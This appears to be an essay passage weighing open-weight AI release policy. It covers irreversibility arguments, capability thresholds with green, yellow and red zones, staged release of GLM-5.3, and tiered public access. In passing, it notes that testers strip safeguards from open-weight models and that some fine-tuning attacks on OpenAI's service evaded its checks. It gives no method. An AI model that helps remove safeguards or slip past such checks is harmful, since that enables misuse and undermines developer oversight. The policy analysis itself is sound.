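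Amodei's company sells access to closed models, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He is right that weights are unreadable, but people can build on a model without reading its weights. Perplexity and the makers of Meditron did so by training existing models further. The cost of servers limits who can run the largest models, though a hospital can rent servers or use a smaller model.

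A better reply to the letter is that publication can't be undone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), a group with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, note that the risks of an open-weight model spread internationally and irreversibly. A developer that keeps a safe model closed for a year too long can still publish it later, but it can't withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it.

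This is a strong reason for caution about the most capable models, but it doesn't show that a ban would work. The best open-weight models come from China, and an American or European ban on publishing weights wouldn't apply to Chinese companies such as Moonshot. Unless the main AI powers agreed on the same limit, law-abiding companies would lose access to models that criminals could still download. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want societies to prepare for misuse, for example by patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

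### More cautious thresholds for release

In November 2026, Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published the framework by Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework recommends that developers treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of ability if they plan to publish its weights.

After releasing a closed model, a developer can still reduce some of the risk through monitoring, account checks and filters, so it can tolerate a more capable model. With open weights, the developer has to assume that the most skilled attacker who wants the model will get it. That attacker can also upload a version with its safeguards removed for people with no technical skills. Developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could get it to do through fine-tuning.

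Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for stripped and maliciously retrained versions, so the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict it to approved users.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong there after publication, only measures elsewhere in society can still help.

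Society's defences also affect the decision to publish a model. A model might be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable in two years, if banks and hospitals have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

The most serious objection is that the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. Developers must make an overall judgement, and by the framework's own account they will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company in a hurry to publish could follow every step and still put its model in the green zone. Regulators would struggle to prove the company wrong without agreed tests and numbers.

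Supporters of openness can also object that the risk of a release depends on what people can already download. If five other models can do the same thing, holding back a sixth deprives defenders of a useful tool and hardly slows attackers. The framework accepts this argument for a single release but, like Wallace and colleagues, warns that small increases add up. Both points are fair, and a developer could address them by comparing its model with what was available a year or two earlier as well as with last month's releases.

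### Staged and tiered access

Staged release delays publication of a model's weights without ruling it out. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights last. During such a delay, defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Testers may also find a reason not to publish the weights at all.

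The delay helps only with problems that people can solve in the time available. A bank can patch its software in a few months, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. Attackers eventually get the same file. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example, but Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI and isn't a neutral judge of its own release.

Özcan and colleagues, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to publish a model openly only if they have credible evidence that they can keep its risks under control. They object that one company can now publish a model after hardly any testing while another considers a similar model too dangerous to release.

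Developers may currently be unable to meet this condition for the most capable models, because testers have removed the safeguards of open-weight models so easily. A developer could still show that its model knows too little to be dangerous. But a strict demand for safeguards that survive retraining would amount to a ban on open weights for frontier models, and people who support the demand should say so.

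Toh and Jain accept that consequence. They propose three tiers of access, which public bodies would administer instead of the developers:

| Tier | Who it is for | Conditions of access | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Students, teachers and the general public | Few, and anonymous use is acceptable | Yes |
| Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration and monitoring, stricter for more capable models | Sometimes |
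| Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | Checks on identity, full records, and access that can be revoked | No |

A model's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it acts, the fields it works in, and its purpose and safety record. It would be placed in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, so a model with modest capability could be in the frontier tier if it acts for long periods without supervision.

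That rule is difficult to apply to published weights because how independently a model acts depends largely on the software around it. Someone could download a model from the learning tier and connect it to tools that let it send e-mails and run programs for hours. Before release, the regulator would have to guess how people might set up the model.

Toh and Jain also argue that a provider can detect and reverse attacks made through its own fine-tuning service. The provider can switch off an altered model once it discovers the change. But some of the attacks on OpenAI's service described earlier got past its checks, so detection is less certain than the proposal assumes.

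Vetting also takes time and can exclude people who have good reasons for access, as when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. A public body might set fairer conditions than a company, but it would have to decide quickly enough to help a security team during an attack. It would also have to persuade foreign developers not to publish a similar model a few months later.
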